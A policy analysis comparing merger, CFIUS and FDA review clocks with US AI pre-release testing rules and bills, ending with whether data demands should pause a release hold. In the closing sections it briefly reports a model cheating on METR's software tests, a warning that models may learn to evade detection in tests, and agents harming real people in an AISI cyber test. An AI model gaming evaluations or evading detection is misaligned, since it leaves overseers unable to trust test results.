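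Some of the 2006 changes have lasted, including the DOJ's two-year limit on most documents and its lighter second search for companies that comply within 90 days. But that second search now covers eight specifications, up from one in 2006.

### Did the reforms reduce the burden?

The reforms probably slowed the growth of the burden but did not reverse it. After 2006, companies searched the files of far fewer people but produced several times as many pages per person. Dropping the oldest quarter of the documents could not offset that increase.

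The savings may still have been large. At the prices and volumes in the 2014 survey, searching 94 custodians instead of 26 would have added about $2.2 million to the median cost of $4.3 million. This estimate assumes the reforms caused the entire fall in the number of custodians, so it is probably too high.

The agencies have a reasonable case for not cutting second requests further. The Justice Department pointed out in 2006 that it needed more information than before because courts often expected a thorough statistical analysis of a merger's effects. An agency that asks for too little may let a harmful merger through or lose in court. Majoras thought some complaints about the requests were unrealistic for this reason.

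Critics object more to what companies had to give up in return. Gotts and Rill, both merger lawyers, argued that the conditions gave the agencies leverage over timing and removed the certainty of the HSR Act's deadlines. The DOJ's later practice supports their argument. In 2018 it promised a decision within 60 days of compliance, but its 2022 model timing agreement made companies wait 90 days, even though the standard number of custodians was still 20.

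## What a pause does to each side's incentives, and other ways to treat missing information

The HSR Act stops the clock until the companies comply with the second request, so the agencies can offer a lighter request in return for more time. If the clock kept running, the companies could wait instead of bargaining.

### One request under two rules

Suppose a review lasts 30 days, and on day 10 the reviewer asks for data that take the company 45 days to produce. The data can't arrive before day 55.

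If the clock keeps running, the review ends on day 30 and the reviewer has to decide without the data, even if the company works hard to produce them. The company also has a reason to delay. If it could produce the data in 10 days, it would do better to wait until day 29, which would leave the reviewer one day to read them instead of ten.

If the clock on a 30-day review stops on day 10 and resumes on day 55, the remaining 20 days end on day 75. With a second request, a new 30-day period would start on day 55 and end on day 85. The company now has a reason to hurry, because each day it saves ends the review a day sooner. But the reviewer can delay the end by asking for more information.

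| | End of review if the clock runs | End of review if the clock stops and resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Company produces the data in 45 days | Day 30, without the data | Day 75 |
| Company takes 60 days | Day 30, without the data | Day 90 |
| Reviewer adds a question that takes 15 more days | Day 30, without the data | Day 90 |

If a request for information stops the clock, a 15-day delay hurts the company equally whether the company or the reviewer causes it. The reviewer only has to spend time reading the answer to its extra question, and it gains 15 days for interviews and other work.

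While the clock runs, a company benefits from delay only if it can go ahead when time runs out. Merging companies can, unless the agency persuades a court to stop them. If a reviewer could refuse permission on day 30, a company that was slow to provide data would risk being refused.

The pause has a similar limit, since it puts pressure only on companies that want to close soon. A company that is still waiting for a foreign regulator loses little by answering slowly.

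### How merging companies respond

Companies in a hurry to close do try to comply quickly, as Congress intended. But they also make tactical choices about when to certify.

Some merging companies certify compliance as early as they can and refuse to give the agency extra time. *After Responding to the Second Request* notes that the agency's internal deadlines for reaching a decision and preparing court papers add to the pressure on staff. The tactic can fail if the response has gaps, as it did for Arch Coal.

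The FTC observed in 2006 that companies also commonly delayed certifying, or promised not to close, when more time might avoid a lawsuit. Officials from both agencies told the Antitrust Modernization Commission that extra time after certification could help senior officials decide whether a challenge was justified. A company with a good case may therefore gain by waiting, because an agency that has to decide before it is ready might sue.

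Companies can also give the agency more time to decide whether to issue a second request by withdrawing and resubmitting their filing. A DOJ official estimated in 2005 that about 60% of companies that did this avoided a second request. That figure doesn't show how many requests the extra time prevented, because companies are more likely to refile when they think they can resolve the agency's concerns quickly.

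Finally, companies can abandon the deal. The American Bar Association's *Guidance for Federal Merger Investigations and Complying with "Second Requests"* reports that in fiscal 1999 and 2000, the agencies issued second requests in 211 deals, companies abandoned 46 deals under investigation, and the agencies challenged 10 in court. Some companies probably gave up because they expected to lose in court, and others because of the delay or cost, but the figures don't separate these reasons. Merger agreements usually have an expiry date, so a long pause can end a deal without a judge deciding whether it was lawful.

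At the Commission's 2005 hearing, lawyers suggested ways out of the pause for companies that expected a lawsuit anyway. Under one proposal, the companies would accept a temporary court order not to close, and the agency would collect its remaining evidence during the lawsuit. Collins suggested letting companies leave the process after a certain time and amount of production. Susan Creighton of the FTC objected that the agency's leaders might not have made up their minds by then, even if staff wanted to sue. Collins acknowledged it would also be hard to decide when the agency had enough information.

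### Why the agencies ask for so much

The agency gets only one second request per company, so staff often treat it as their only chance to get information, according to *The Merger Review Process*. They sometimes have to issue it before they know which products and issues matter.

The agencies have made a related argument about limits on custodians. Creighton told the Antitrust Modernization Commission that investigations are "iterative" and that the issues change as staff learn more. An employee who seems unimportant in the first month may turn out to have written the key analysis of a competitor's prices.

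When the agencies ask for too much, their staff have to go through the answers, and the American Bar Association's guidance notes that they have other deals to review. This gives the agencies a reason to narrow a request, but the company bears most of the expense of answering it.

In its 2006 reform paper, the FTC reported that most of its second-request investigations had led to a challenge, a settlement or a change to the deal. This suggests the FTC did not issue requests casually. It is weaker evidence about how broad the requests were, because an agency can have good reason to investigate a merger and still ask for far more documents than it needs.

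The American Bar Association told the Commission that giving the agency a "second bite", or another chance to collect evidence, in cases heading for court could reduce its incentive to ask for everything at once. The DOJ's 2006 reforms applied this idea by postponing much of the document collection until after a lawsuit began.

Another option is to set a firm end date for the review. The International Chamber of Commerce recommended this to the Commission, citing the EU and Canada, where reviews then lasted at most about five months. Robert Kramer, a DOJ official, warned that companies could game a fixed deadline by delivering a huge batch of documents just before it. Creighton said any time limit should start only after full production. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the European Commission stop its merger clock when companies fail to supply information it has demanded.

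A group of merger lawyers proposed an option they called "HSR plus", in which companies could choose to submit much of the important material at the outset and the agency would promise to finish within a set time, such as five months. The American Bar Association doubted that fuller filings would reduce the total work, because the agencies would probably still ask for a lot more to prepare for possible lawsuits.

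### CFIUS: short deadlines while the clock runs

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in US businesses, and some property deals, for national security risks. Most filings are voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to file because the government normally can't reopen a deal that CFIUS has cleared. If a deal hasn't been cleared, CFIUS can review it even after it closes, and the president can order the buyer to sell.

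CFIUS has 45 days to review a full filing, called a notice, and, if necessary, another 45 to investigate. In extraordinary circumstances, it can extend the investigation by 15 days. If it refers the deal to the president, the president has 15 days to decide. One notice can therefore take up to 120 days, plus any time added for weekends, holidays and government shutdowns.

A question from CFIUS doesn't stop this clock. The companies must answer within three business days unless CFIUS grants a written request for more time. If they miss the deadline, CFIUS can reject their notice under a Treasury regulation reproduced by FindLaw. The companies then have no clearance and must file again if they still want it, so they can't gain by withholding an answer until the review period ends.

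CFIUS can also reject a notice if the deal changes materially or new information contradicts what the companies said. In one of the regulation's examples, the companies say the buyer won't acquire a division that does classified government work. On day 40 of the 45-day review, they tell CFIUS that the division is included. CFIUS can reject the notice instead of trying to assess the division in five days.

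The companies must also certify everything they submitted after the original notice. CFIUS can't conclude its work without this final certification, which it requests several days before the review or investigation ends.

CFIUS rarely rejects notices. Its annual report for 2025 covers 207 notices, of which the committee investigated 114, extended 8 and rejected 3, so at most three failed because of late answers. The threat of rejection may be enough to make companies answer on time, though CFIUS may also readily give them more time.

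Refiling is much more common. Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices and refiled 51 of them, or 25% of all notices, up from 20% in 2024 and 18% in 2023 (Clifford Chance, 2026). CFIUS has to approve a withdrawal and can require the companies to file again. A new notice starts a new 45-day review, so a deal that companies withdraw on day 90 and refile could spend 180 days under review and investigation, even without an extension. Fixed periods therefore don't always produce a fixed end date. Companies may refile to negotiate security conditions as well as to supply missing information, so the 25% doesn't measure how often information is late.

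CFIUS also tends to use the time it has. In 2025 the median case that ended in an investigation took 91 days. That is one day more than the two 45-day periods combined, because a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next business day. The median case that ended in the first review took 45 days.

The CFIUS clock does stop when government funding lapses, and the companies under review can do nothing to restart it. The shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 paused every case for six weeks, and CFIUS excludes those days from its averages. In 2026, a lapse that affected parts of just one member, the Department of Homeland Security, stopped the clock from 14 February to 30 April.

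CFIUS can also delay the start of the review until a notice is complete. In 2025 it took an average of 3.4 business days to accept a formal notice and 5.4 to comment on a draft. These averages leave out the time companies spend revising their drafts before the official clock starts.

Three business days may be enough to find a contract or explain who controls an investment fund, but rarely to produce new data. In the example with 45 days of work, CFIUS would have to give the companies much more time while its own clock ran, reject the notice, or let them withdraw and refile.

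### Medical devices: a pause with a limit

For many medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stops the review clock when it needs more information, but it limits how long the company can take to reply. It does this for premarket notifications, known as 510(k)s, in which a company tries to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The company can't sell the device until the FDA agrees.

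The FDA (2022) aims to decide 95% of these notifications within 90 "FDA days", which count only the time the agency spends reviewing a notification. It generally contacts the company within the first 60 days. If the notification lacks information that the company can't supply quickly, the FDA can put the review on hold by sending an additional-information request.

The clock resumes where it stopped when the company sends a complete response. If the FDA puts a notification on hold on day 60 and the company responds 45 days later, the remaining 30 FDA days end on day 135. If the company took the full 180 days allowed, those 30 days would end on day 270.

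The FDA decides whether a response is complete. If the company misses even one listed problem, the notification goes back on hold as though the clock had never resumed, and the 180 days still run from the original request. A company that sends an incomplete response on day 150 has only 30 days left to fix it. After 180 days, the FDA considers the notification withdrawn, and the company must submit a new one to continue, as NIH's *Additional Information Requests* (2024) explains.

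The underlying regulation allows the FDA to treat a notification as withdrawn after only 30 days, but the FDA automatically gives every company the longer period. Companies applying instead for a humanitarian device exemption, which covers devices that treat rare conditions, typically have 75 days and can ask for up to 360.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA let companies take up to 180 days beyond the usual deadline. The FDA (2022) ended this policy in a separate notice, partly because closing abandoned files sooner would help it manage its other reviews. It also expected the shorter limit to help new devices reach patients faster.

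About two-thirds of notifications appear to receive one of these holds, according to Innolitics' *FDA Additional Information Request Response*. Innolitics sells help with these responses and gives no source, so the figure is only a rough guide. But even at half that rate, holds would be routine in device review, whereas the merger agencies issue second requests in only about 2% of eligible deals.

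A goal that counts only FDA days could tempt the agency to put more notifications on hold, because time on hold doesn't count. The FDA and the industry therefore share a second goal for the average total time to a decision, which includes the company's time. That goal was 128 days for notifications received in fiscal 2023 and fell to 112 for those received in fiscal 2025. It stays at 112 for 2026 and 2027 but could drop to 108 if certain conditions are met. The average excludes the fastest and slowest 2% of cases.

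These are performance goals, and missing one does not clear the device. If the FDA has not decided after 100 FDA days, it must tell the company in writing what is preventing a decision and when it expects to finish.

### New drugs: a set extension for new material

For new drugs, the FDA's review clock usually keeps running while the agency waits for the company to answer its questions. But if the company submits a large amount of new material during the review, the FDA may extend its deadline by a fixed period to study it.

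The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* contains the current terms under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within 6 months, counted from the end of an initial 60-day check of the application.

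The extra time applies to a "major amendment", such as a report on a new clinical trial or a major reanalysis of an old one. Such an amendment may delay the FDA's target date by three months, or by two for an application to change how a company makes an approved drug. The FDA can extend the date only once in each round of review. Except in rare cases, it should do so only if the new material could resolve the remaining problems and lead to approval in that round.

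The length of the extension doesn't depend on how long the company took to prepare the material. Suppose a standard application's target date is 31 December and the FDA asks for a new analysis in June. If the company submits a major amendment in November, the FDA can move the date to 31 March. If the analysis isn't ready by 31 December, the FDA has no amendment on which to base an extension.

The FDA can then send a complete response letter, which explains why it can't approve the application as it stands. The company has to resubmit, and the FDA aims to review the new version within two or six months, depending on how much has changed. Because the company can't sell the drug without approval, it gains nothing by letting the clock run out.

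The rules also discourage companies from leaving things out at the start. If the FDA finds it needs to inspect a factory the company didn't list properly, it can extend the date by up to three months. It can also refuse to accept an incomplete application. If the company insists on a review anyway, the FDA generally won't look at later amendments or ask for missing information.

In August 2026, the FDA proposed new terms for its drug reviews in fiscal 2028 to 2032. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the terms would let the FDA extend its review deadline once, by three months, when a company needs to resolve problems found in a factory inspection. An outside body would also study why the FDA extends its deadlines and how to avoid unnecessary extensions. After September 2027, the FDA can collect the fees that help fund these reviews only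 if Congress passes new legislation.

### The four clocks compared

| Review | Who stops the clock? | For how long? | Who judges the answer? | What happens on silence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger second request | The FTC or DOJ | Until both companies substantially comply, or the buyer alone in a tender offer; a new period of 30 or 10 days follows | The reviewing agency, or a court if the agency sues | The companies can't close, and the filing lapses 18 months after they made it |
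| CFIUS notice | Nobody, though a lapse in government funding stops it | No pause for questions; answers are due in three business days unless CFIUS allows longer | CFIUS | CFIUS can reject the notice |
| FDA medical device notification | The FDA | Until a complete response, up to 180 days; the old clock then resumes | The FDA | The FDA treats the notification as withdrawn |
| FDA new drug application | Nobody, but the FDA can extend its target date after a major amendment | Three months, once per round of review | The FDA | The clock keeps running, and the FDA can decline to approve the drug in that round |

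## What present and proposed AI release rules do when the reviewer wants more

In the US, federal testing of AI models before release is voluntary, so a developer that finds the government's questions too burdensome can stop cooperating. Several bills and company proposals would change that. Comparing them with a second request requires knowing how long the hold lasts, whether the reviewer can demand more data, whether a demand extends the hold, and what happens if testing isn't finished in time.

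### The June executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to certain models for "up to 30 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could make the US less competitive.

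The framework applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that is dangerous for another reason, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, might not qualify.

The 30 days count back from a release date that the developer chooses, whereas the merger waiting period runs forward from complete filings. No official has to accept the developer's submission as complete before the 30 days begin, so the government can't delay the release by finding gaps in the submission.

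The order provides for government access to the model so that the government can run its own tests, but it doesn't mention demands for more data, or the developer's test results or logs. It has no procedure for extending the 30 days, and it doesn't require the government to finish testing before the developer releases the model. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance", meaning a requirement to get government approval first.

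If the government asked on day 10 for test results that took 45 days to produce, the developer could still release the model on day 30. Under the merger rules, it would have to wait until day 85.

Developers may still choose to wait. The order sets no penalty for staying out of the framework, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts or becoming trusted partners. A developer that wants those benefits might agree to give the government a few more weeks, as merging companies do in a timing agreement. But it would have less reason to agree than merging companies do, because the order doesn't let the government sue to block a release.

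### The framework the White House has not published

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework, and the White House finalised it in early August. The framework could settle the points the order leaves open, but few people outside the government have seen it. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House planned to share the details only with selected companies. An official told Axios that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News.

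Most of what is publicly known about Trump's AI framework comes from people who described it to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework provides for a 30-day review of closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Models under review stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

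Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Test results for an early version may not apply to the final one, but testing a near-final version leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the tests reveal.

Officials from across the administration will take part in the review, with no single office in charge. A developer could receive overlapping questions from several agencies unless the framework limits requests to one, as the merger rules do.

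Axios reported nothing about further data requests, extensions or unfinished tests. The framework may cover all three, but the public can't check. This secrecy also makes it hard for developers outside the selected group to plan releases. Merging companies, by contrast, can read the rules on second requests before they sign a deal, even if they can't predict whether they will receive one.

### The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

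On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, not a release hold, to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw public access entirely, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*.

A security vulnerability prompted the decision, and people disagree about how serious it was. Bullock takes no side, but objects that the government seemed to have been caught by surprise and relied on powers not designed for AI models. Anthropic had no due process, and Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

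Officials learned about the vulnerability after Fable 5 was public, so a hold before release would not have addressed it. The executive order didn't prevent the restriction, because its statement about licensing restricts agencies only when they act under that section, and another section preserves their existing legal powers. A developer could therefore give the government its full 30 days and still face export controls afterwards.

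The government also intervened in June over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. No statute set a timetable for either intervention. By contrast, a company that receives a second request knows what the agency wants and how long the final waiting period will last once it complies.

On 4 August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators pressed the administration to explain how it judges a model's risk to national security, according to Warner's office in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Warner's office called the responses to the two companies' models "haphazard".

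### Mandatory access under Warner's bill

Warner had introduced a bill in July that would make early access compulsory. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a developer to give an NSA centre access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before releasing it. That access would include the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and any software needed to run it. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this requirement perhaps the central proposal in a wider package of Warner's AI bills.

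With the weights, the NSA could run any tests it wanted without asking the developer for anything else, which would remove some of the need for a second request. But the NSA couldn't learn from the weights what the developer had found in its own tests or how the model had behaved during training. The section on access doesn't let the NSA demand those records or extend the 21 days.

If the NSA hasn't finished testing by day 21, a developer that provided access on time can apparently release the model anyway. The bill requires the NSA to share security guidance based on its tests, but developers don't have to follow the guidance, and the NSA has no deadline for issuing it.

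The bill's penalty clause makes this less clear. A developer breaks the law by failing to provide access in time, but the fine is at least $100,000 for each day its model is on the market without the NSA's guidance. If a developer skipped the review and the NSA issued its guidance 40 days after the release, the fine would be at least $4 million. If the NSA took 80 days, the fine for the same violation would be at least $8 million.

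The bill calls the guidance voluntary and fines only developers that break the access rule, so the clause probably doesn't require every developer to get the guidance before release. Under a broader reading that did require it, the hold would last until the NSA finished, with no time limit.

Before starting an enforcement action, the government would have to give a developer notice and seven days to fix the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. This weakens the penalty, since a developer could release a model early, wait for the notice and then withdraw it, although a public withdrawal would be embarrassing and would annoy customers.

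In September, Warner proposed another bill with a longer period, 45 days. More time would allow slower tests and more questions, though a developer could still stall until the period ended.

### OpenAI's deadline for the government

OpenAI's proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the order, would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before public release. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but couldn't block it, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

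OpenAI proposes that Congress set a deadline for each evaluation but doesn't suggest a number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

This protects developers if CAISI has too few staff, which is a reasonable concern because it would be new to this work. But OpenAI doesn't address what happens when CAISI is late because the developer hasn't supplied something CAISI needs. OpenAI's examples are all problems on the government's side, but "other constraints" could also cover missing data. Under that reading, a developer could cause the delay and then release its model because of it.

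Congress could fix this by allowing release without penalty only if the developer had answered every request by a certain date. It would still be unclear who decides whether an answer is complete.

OpenAI also proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier AI systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation, which would give developers a reason to finish the evaluation. A developer that released its model after CAISI missed the deadline could sell it to the public but might not be able to sell it to the government. The strength of this incentive would depend on how much the developer earned from federal customers.

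OpenAI also wants clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation. Without them, a developer that updated its model every few weeks could face repeated reviews, or could avoid review by presenting a major new model as an update.

### Powers to block a release

Anthropic has proposed letting governments block or deter the release of models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. Developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results and submit to independent evaluation. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated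 violations.

Anthropic later published bill text that would also let the government block a release. Unlike a second request, that power would require the government to already have evidence of danger. The Next Web describes no review period in Anthropic's framework for gathering that evidence, though the required tests and evaluations would provide some of it.

Senate negotiators have discussed a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The developer would therefore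 have to go to court, whereas in merger law the agency must do so. Court delays would hurt the developer more than the government.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions. This resembles a demand for more information. But the senators had published no text by mid-September, so it wasn't clear whether developers would have to hold back a model until they had answered.

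By the end of that month, the talks had stalled, and senators weren't sure they could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, published a separate set of six principles. They included a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) but, as principles, didn't set deadlines.

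### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the government suspend a model for a fixed time. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes no routine hold before release. A developer would have to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks by the time of release, but wouldn't have to wait for anyone to review it.

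The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days. A full provisional order followed by a full final order would last 135 days. The secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding.

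Missing data alone would not justify an order. However, each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the summary doesn't rule out including further test results among them. The developer would then have a reason to hurry, as merging companies do after a second request. But if it never produced the results, a provisional order would still expire on day 45, and the secretary would need enough other evidence to issue a final order.

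Developers would have more protection than Anthropic had in June. They could ask for a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. The bill would also make these orders the only way the federal government could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably stop officials from using export controls for the same purpose, though they might argue they were acting on other grounds.

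The bill gives its strongest right to information to private organisations licensed by the government as verifiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would have to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records and test results at any time, so it wouldn't have to put all its questions into one request. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. A developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, but the refusal would not by itself delay a release.

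### The nearest match

None of these rules and proposals is known to contain a true equivalent of the second request. An equivalent would stop the clock until the developer supplied the data, then give the reviewer a fixed period to study them.

The closest match to a second request is in an older bill from Sen. Josh Hawley, described in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. They would have to supply information the department requested, and couldn't deploy a system unless they had complied. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, about 19 times the maximum daily penalty for closing a merger early.

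Like a second request, this would make release depend on the developer's answer. But the bill sets no waiting period for individual models, and its 90-day deadline is only for setting up the programme. The department could keep asking for more information. Once a developer had complied, it wouldn't have to wait for the department to read the material, so the department might be tempted to find answers incomplete to gain time.

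The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025. A year later, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

In the table, "not stated" means that the available text or reporting contains no provision on the point.

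| Rule or proposal | How long is the hold? | Can the reviewer demand more data? | Does a demand extend the hold? | What if testing is unfinished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Not stated | Not stated | The developer can release |
| August framework, unpublished | 30 days, voluntary | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| June export controls on Fable 5 | No hold before release; no statutory timetable afterwards | No set procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable |
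| Warner's July bill | At least 21 days | Only what the NSA needs to run the model | No | The developer can apparently release if it gave access on time |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A deadline set by Congress, length not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The developer can release without penalty if CAISI is late |
| Anthropic's framework | Not stated | Developers must submit to independent evaluation | Not stated | Not stated, but government could block a dangerous model |
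| Senate draft, unpublished | Not stated | Perhaps, as proof of reasonable precautions | Not stated | Not stated, but government could block an unsafe model |
| FRONTIER Act | No routine hold; emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Licensed verifiers can see the largest developers' records at any time | No | The developer can release unless an order applies |
| Hawley's 2025 bill | No fixed period | Yes | The developer can't deploy until it complies | Not stated |

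## Whether a demand for more evaluation data should pause a release hold

Pausing a hold works best when the developer controls how long the answer takes, because the developer then has a reason to hurry. How much control the developer has depends on the request. The testing body might ask for records the developer already has, ask the developer to run new tests, or need more time for its own tests.

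### Records the developer already has

A developer usually holds test logs, incident reports, staff surveys and data on how its employees use a model. Testers want these partly because public summaries can leave out important details. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in a private version of the same report was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

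METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

Testers also ask for records because a model's behaviour in a test may not show how it behaves elsewhere. In June 2026, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that a future model might misbehave less in tests only because it had learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

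Substantial compliance is fairly easy to define for existing records. The testing body can specify which records it wants and what dates they should cover. The developer can then certify that it has supplied them and list any gaps, as merging companies do. METR used a simple version of this in 2025, when OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

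But complete records may still be unconvincing. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and agreed that the risk it discussed was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". If substantial compliance required proving the conclusion, Anthropic would have failed even though METR agreed with the conclusion. A testing body that wants a better survey is asking for new work rather than existing records.

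The developer controls how quickly it hands over existing records, so a pause puts pressure on the right party. The testing body also needs time to study them. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they examined performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was studying the pace of Anthropic's research, so a review of one model might be quicker, but a testing body would probably still need more than a few days with the records after they arrived.

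### New tests the developer must run

New tests can take weeks even if the developer works hard. Suppose the testing body wants to know whether a model can do tasks that take a skilled person 32 hours. People must first attempt the tasks to show how long they take. Two attempts at each of 50 such tasks would need at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million, according to the LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Fourteen specialists each working 40 hours a week would need about 40 days.

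That leaves out the time it takes to design the tasks, and the design work still depends on people. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of those evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The developer decides how many people and computers to use, so it has much control over how long the testing takes. But the testing body decides what to test, and any change to its instructions could mean starting again. It also has to decide how to score the results, which can matter a great deal.

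METR's main measure of a model is its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of METR's software tasks. eWeek (2026) reported that its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

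A developer could therefore run a test exactly as asked and still not produce a usable score. Substantial compliance would have to mean running an agreed test and handing over the full logs, whatever the result. The agreement would need to cover the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and computing power available to the model, and the scoring. Otherwise a developer in a hurry might make only a few weak attempts, which would make the model look less capable than it is.

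A pause is reasonable here if the testing body has settled on a method before the clock stops. The developer should not have to wait while the testing body works one out.

### Tests the testing body runs itself

The testing body needs working access to the model to run its own tests, and perhaps help in setting it up. Substantial compliance could mean providing both, after which the testing body controls how long the tests take.

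METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, according to its report on the model. Four weeks would fit within a 30-day hold, but problems on the tester's side can take that long to fix. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its testing only around 1 October. If a release hold had depended on those tests, the developer would have waited at least four weeks while AISI improved its security.

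If a demand for more data paused the release hold, the testing body could gain time by working slowly. The clock should stop only while the access the developer provides isn't working. If the tests need longer for other reasons, a fixed extension would be fairer.

All of this assumes that the developer has to take part. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that dislikes a pause can leave. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026). By late September 2026, Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI twice within a month (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The US government had also asked developers not to give AISI new models before release, but it reversed that request by October (The Straits Times 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing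 of AI models*).

### One demand under four rules

Suppose a model is under a 30-day hold. On day 20 the testing body demands a new test, such as the comparison with human specialists, that takes the developer 40 days. The data arrive on day 60.

The table compares four rules. Under the second-request rule, a new 30-day period starts when the data arrive. The capped pause stops the original clock for at most 45 days, and the clock then resumes with 10 days left. The fixed extension adds 45 days to the hold, however long the data take to arrive. The numbers in brackets are the days the testing body has with the data before the hold ends.

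| Rule | Answer takes 20 days | Answer takes 40 days | Answer takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Day 30 (0) | Day 30 (0) | Day 30 (0) |
| Second-request pause | Day 70 (30) | Day 90 (30) | Day 110 (30) |
| Pause capped at 45 days | Day 50 (10) | Day 70 (10) | Day 75 (0) |
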